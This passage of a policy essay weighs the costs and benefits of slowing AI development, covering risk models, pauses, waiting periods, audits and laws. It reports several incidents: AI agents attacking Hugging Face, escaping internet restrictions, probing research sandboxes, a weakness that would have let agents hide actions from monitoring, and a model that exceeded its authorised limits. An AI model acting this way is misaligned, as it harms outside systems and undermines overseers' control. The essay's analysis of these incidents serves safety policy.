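Longer lives would justify more risk than wealth alone, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra purchases do. People would be risking years of life to gain more of them. When $\gamma$ is 2, the 10% risk that the median AI researcher gave in the latest AI Impacts survey is too high to accept for wealth alone, but well below the limit if AI also doubles lifespans. The economic case for taking a large risk therefore rests mainly on medicine, and doubling the human lifespan is one of the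 least certain benefits predicted for AI.

People who care more about the distant future are not always more cautious. With almost no discounting and $\gamma$ at 2, the limit for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, it rises to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would consider extinction far worse. It also compares using AI only with never using it, so people cannot wait until the risk falls. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds the option to pause. After correcting a coding error in 2025, he reported that some pauses are worthwhile in certain cases.

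### People who die while cures wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known arguments about the harm of delay. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) calculated that every second of delay in settling other galaxies could prevent an enormous number of future lives. But it concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even ten million years of delay would waste less than 1% of their potential. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth more than avoiding that delay.

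The answer changes if only people who are already alive count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this point of view and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing as well as most diseases. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below

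$$1 - \frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%$$

If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait while researchers make AI safer, the best delay in Bostrom's simplest model is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the risk today, $r$ is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in the large brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. The table uses his death rates, $1/40$ and $1/1{,}400$.

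| Risk today | Safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 10% | No delay | 5 weeks | 19 months |
| 20% | No delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is short when progress on safety is very fast, because the safety work is soon done. It is also short when progress on safety is slow and the risk is low, because waiting achieves little.

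The delay that cut the risk from 10% to 8% falls slightly short by this standard if it takes a year, because 2.5% of people die in the meantime and the delay is worth 2.2%. But a death rate of $1/40$ is too high for a short delay. It gives the right average lifespan but assumes that deaths are spread evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young and unlikely to die soon. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, a one-year delay is clearly worthwhile, and the best delay in the same case rises from five weeks to more than five years. So even if only people now alive matter, the case against a short delay is weaker than the table suggests.

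Bostrom also adds assumptions to the model that make the best time to launch superintelligence later or earlier. Discounting the future usually favours waiting, as does assuming that the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth. An earlier launch is favoured if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, or if society gives extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

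He thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and might use it to help with the safety work. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks or months, so he thinks the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach depends on developers being willing to stop when their system is most valuable, and on the system being safe to test.

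The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding AI up, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he leaves future generations for later work, which is a very large omission. A reader who replied to the paper on the forum LessWrong expects people to quote it as a general case for acceleration anyway. Many people also care about things besides the length of their own lives, such as whether their children and their culture survive them. An old person who would gain from an early launch of superintelligence might still oppose it for the sake of a grandchild.

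### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Halting technological progress is dangerous if the world already has dangerous technologies. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology in general usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, because people would spend less time at each dangerous stage of development. They would also become richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

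Whether slower development reduces the total risk depends on the kind of risk. State risk comes from living with technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from developing something new. Suppose the world faces a state risk of 0.1% a year until it develops better defences. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%, and if progress is twice as fast, it is about 4.9%. Suppose instead that reaching the same point requires ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6% at any speed, as long as rushing doesn't make each experiment more dangerous. If rushing doubles the danger of each one, the total rises to about 18%.

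Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise this. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that merely bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged, but that faster growth raises it if the danger increases more than in proportion to the pace. They still find that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as any state risk exists. In the abstract of a later version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they add that this rate "may easily be high".

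This is a strong argument against halting all technology forever, but a much weaker one against slowing AI in particular, because the risk of losing control of a new superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. The result for technology in general also does not show what happens if people slow one dangerous field while medicine and clean energy continue. The argument still applies to AI in one respect, since a delay prolongs other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that advanced AI might help prevent. A discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* on the Effective Altruism Forum raises a further objection from Yudkowsky. Extra people and computing power may do more to help someone build an unsafe AGI than a safe one, so general growth could favour the unsafe kind.

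Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating, criticised an earlier version that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, that version assumed that risk grows with consumption, but technology is the more plausible cause. If technology is the cause, a society could not make itself safe just by consuming less. The later versions link risk directly to technology, which answers part of this criticism.

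### How slowing down could backfire

A country or company that slows down may simply let a less careful rival get there first. Suppose a careful developer would face a 10% risk of catastrophe now and 8% after a delay, while its rival's system carries a 15% risk. If the rival has a 30% chance of overtaking during the delay, the total risk is

$$0.7 \times 8\% + 0.3 \times 15\% = 10.1\%$$

The delay has made the world slightly less safe. The delay would have helped if the rival had less than about a 29% chance of overtaking, or if the rival had agreed to slow down too. The objection to one developer pausing is therefore stronger when the pause is longer and the developer's lead is smaller.

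A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. If governments stopped large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, the cost of a given piece of AI work might continue to fall fourfold each year. After two years, developers could do 16 times as much for the same money, and people would have had no experience with the systems in between. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push research into secret military projects, or require such strict enforcement that it strengthened authoritarian government. He presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are. They are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that most pauses would fail.

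The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action that might cause serious harm even without proof that it will. He points out that precautions have risks too. A regulator that demands more tests of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. If every option carries some risk, a principle that forbids all risky options forbids everything, including doing nothing.

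This objection defeats the simplest case for caution, in which any chance of disaster is enough to justify stopping, but not a comparison of the risks on both sides, such as the 2.2% calculation. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harms, as long as people also count the downsides of those precautions.

### Which arguments depend on how large the change is?

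If AI turns out to matter about as much as the internet, there is little reason to slow down research on the most advanced systems. Some of the arguments for caution would still apply to how people use AI, because companies would still ignore some of the harm they do to others and some mistakes would be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after discovering that the models harm learning. That is a reason to try a product in a few schools first, which doesn't require anyone to stop building better models. The argument that institutions adapt slowly depends more on the speed of the change than on its size. Even a modest change could overwhelm an employment office if it happened in three years instead of thirty.

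Slowing the development of AI itself is much easier to justify if AI could cause a permanent catastrophe, which is an outcome in the upper part of the range. But most of the case against slowing down also depends on outcomes in that part of the range. An ordinary technology would not cure ageing or make the economy grow by 10% a year, so delaying it would do little harm. If Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain is right, a year's delay would leave output less than 0.1% lower than it would have been. Jones notes that the largest benefits and the largest risks are most likely to occur in the same futures.

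The case for a delay depends less on whether AI will be transformative than it first appears, because so little is at stake if AI is ordinary. Suppose there is a 35% chance that AI will be transformative, and that only transformative AI carries the 10% risk, which a delay would cut to 8%. If AI is ordinary, the delay sacrifices the same fraction of the benefits and achieves nothing. But if transformative AI would be worth 100 times as much as ordinary AI, the largest fraction worth sacrificing is 2.1%, compared with 2.2% if AI were certain to be transformative. Even with a 5% chance of transformative AI, it is still 1.8%. Doubt about whether the delay works matters far more. If AI is certain to be transformative but the delay has only a one in four chance of lowering the risk, the limit drops to about 0.6%.

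## What does cautious development involve, and how much of it is happening?

Delay is only one form of caution, and most of the others let development continue.

| Form of caution | What it does | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Finds faults and dangerous abilities while few people depend on the system | Nearly every outcome, unless the system behaves differently in tests |
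| Capability thresholds | Require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous | A large change that may or may not come |
| Outside audit | Lets independent people check a company's claims | Any outcome in which companies would otherwise judge themselves |
| Slowing or pausing | Gives researchers and governments more time | Catastrophes that nobody could undo |
| Limits on access | Keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them | Deliberate misuse, though they can make a seizure of power easier |
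| Resilience | Helps society withstand damage and repair it | Any harm people can recover from |

Testing a model just before release is no longer early enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a final check before release could not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse once customers have access.

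Capability thresholds restrict developers little if AI stalls, because no model then reaches them. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and, as Axios reported, gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. But a threshold works only if developers can tell when a model has crossed it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. METR's tasks quickly became too easy, which supports their view. It is also a reason to set thresholds well below the dangerous level, so that a measurement error does less harm.

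### Restriction or resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody steals a restricted model, or a rival builds an equally good one, the protection disappears all at once. *AI as Normal Technology* also argues that restriction concentrates power among those who still have access.

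*AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, which spreads defences across society. Its proposals include protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that other defences need, and taking steps that would help whatever AI turns out to be. Several weak defences can combine into a strong one. If four defences each stop half of all attacks and fail independently, together they stop about 94%. If one collapses, the other three still stop about 88%.

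The main objection is that some harms are too large to deal with after they happen. Banks can survive if 6% of attempted frauds succeed, but it would be a disaster if 6% of attempts to release an engineered pandemic succeeded. If people permanently lost control of AI, nobody could repair the damage. This is a strong reason to restrict the few abilities that could cause such harms, but a weak reason to restrict AI in general.

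Restricting a model can also give people time to build resilience. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Attackers could have used it to run their own code on other people's systems. If a company keeps a powerful model to itself for a few weeks, defenders can repair such flaws before attackers can use the model. But Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, and they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them. A defence protects people only after it reaches them, and it can spread as slowly as any other technology.

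Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Doing so requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, and officials find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than changes throughout society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments that don't improve to end up taking drastic measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

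### What developers have paused

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is direct evidence that competition can weaken a voluntary promise, even at a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

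Later that year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after one of them got around internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

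OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most advanced models offline, with a stored copy of web pages for the agents to browse. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company plans to restore access when its safeguards are good enough but hasn't explained what that would require.

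This is good evidence that even a short pause can make AI development safer, though OpenAI decided for itself when to start and end the pause. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

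Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. By November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. CEO Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company is moving more than 100 staff from improving models to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

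At METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days, six weeks of progress lengthens the best time horizon by about 25% to 39%. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than that, because smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also released two new frontier models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic went public less than two weeks before announcing the delay, and its share price rose on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently tolerated a six-week delay. Amodei says he will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January, which would test investors' tolerance much more.

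### A speed limit on self-improvement

In September, Amodei proposed three steps for developing AI more carefully. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of progress, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

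In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a US law based on these ideas. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally, and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until it had matching safeguards.

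Amodei's most unusual proposal is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop a more capable successor. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast the company is already moving. If each new model is needed to build the next, the wait adds directly to the time between models.

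| Time to build each model | Models a year with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait between models hardly slows a company that takes four months to develop each one, but it cuts output by two thirds at a company that takes a week. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the technology became. This precaution would therefore slow development significantly only if recursive self-improvement took off.

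Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even Amodei's longer waiting periods are too short, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that progress could speed up despite the limit, because companies could keep working with people and older models during the wait, and because the rule limits how often new models contribute to research, not how much better each one is than the last.

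OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day by proposing to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove it had reliable safeguards for one level of ability before moving to the next. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the outlet's report, says OpenAI wants to track ability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that companies calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limit or what would happen to a company that broke it.

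### Auditors inside the companies

Anthropic has acted on the first of Amodei's September proposals. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, except for limited redactions of material such as customer data. This improves on reviews in which a company chooses what outsiders see. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that evaluators have received all that "employee-like access" implies, because companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

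Financial ties to developers can also give evaluators a conflict of interest. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer they assess. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, or what evaluators should see and report. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by charging every developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

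The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers more of the industry. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards by 31 January. They will only "aim" to hold the board reviews by then.

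The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump describes it as "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and could profit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair, because each developer hires its own auditor and the accord is only a page long. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

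Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met leading AI companies in August to clarify how it would treat their most advanced models, but it kept the rulebook private. Smaller developers objected. Secrecy may protect sensitive details, but it also prevents the public from checking whether anyone follows the rules.

### Laws with penalties

The European Union has the strongest regulatory powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose AI models, order them to restrict or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, until at least December 2027.

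American states have passed narrower laws. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois regulates some uses of AI directly. Since 2025, for example, it has barred companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

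A law that lets companies write their own standards can also lead them to write documents that satisfy the law but don't guide their decisions. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a different policy for its own decisions.

| Measure | Who checks it | Who can enforce it | Does it survive competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' pauses | Mostly the developers | Nobody outside the company | Probably only while they are short or rivals also slow down |
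| Evaluators inside companies | METR and other evaluators | Nobody, though they can publish what they find | Probably, because it costs far less than a pause |
| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | No formal mechanism | Probably, because it asks for little |
| California and New York laws | State officials, who rely on companies' reports | State authorities, with small fines | Yes, since large rivals face the same rules |
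| EU rules for AI models | The European Commission | The Commission, with large fines and recalls | Yes, unless companies keep models out of Europe |

None of these measures makes American developers slow down together. An agreement among competitors to do so could count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A law would remove that doubt and prevent companies from gaining an advantage by refusing to slow down.

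Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and want to act, but Trump could veto what they pass. Meanwhile, federal agencies can use existing law. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might be vulnerable to such a case.

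### Too little or unnecessary?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Casar says slowing down is not enough. Westover and Sheffield fear that weak regulation could give companies official approval to continue dangerous development.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of Amodei's plan but does not trust Anthropic to support it. He notes that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. As an easy test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

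Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks this objection is weak because the American lead is large. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country capable of building such systems. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition comes from fear of China and how much comes from his belief that developers can already build advanced AI safely, which he asserts without much explanation.

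Trump doesn't think a ban or a slowdown is needed. He praises "tremendous self-policing" by the companies and promised in September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also disagrees with the calls to slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay shows that a company can act alone when it finds a fault in its own product, but not that it would hold back a model it considered good enough when the remaining risk fell mostly on other people.

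Almost everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers built fewer models. But a slowdown could suit the leading developers, whose costs rise with each generation of models, and strict rules could keep smaller rivals out. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the companies are pausing for safety or making a strategic retreat. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stirring up fear to shape the rules in its favour. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI in public and mostly distrust the industry. These motives don't determine whether a measure would reduce the risk.

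### Measures that make sense either way

Governments and companies can require developers to report incidents without first agreeing on how much AI will change the world. Reports help companies fix faulty products even if AI is an ordinary technology, and if it is far more dangerous, they may provide the only warning before an irreversible failure. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which gave those organisations a chance to look for damage.

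Better computer security is worthwhile for similar reasons. Hospitals and banks need protection from ordinary criminals even if AI stops improving, and the same protection makes it harder for AI systems to break in. Protecting AI models prevents commercial theft, and developers need that protection to keep any dangerous abilities restricted. Stronger defences against disease would save lives in natural outbreaks even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

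Independent tests before high-stakes use would catch both an inaccurate hospital tool and a model that can plan an attack. Keeping companies liable for harm they carelessly cause would encourage such tests. Amodei and thezvi both support liability but think it is not enough on its own.

Permanent bans and long pauses make sense only if AI could cause an irreversible disaster. But a legislature could give a regulator the staff, expertise and legal authority to stop a dangerous training run without deciding that any current one is dangerous. The regulator could then act in days if AI proved dangerous, instead of waiting for a new law, and the authority would have few downsides and might never be used if AI proved ordinary.
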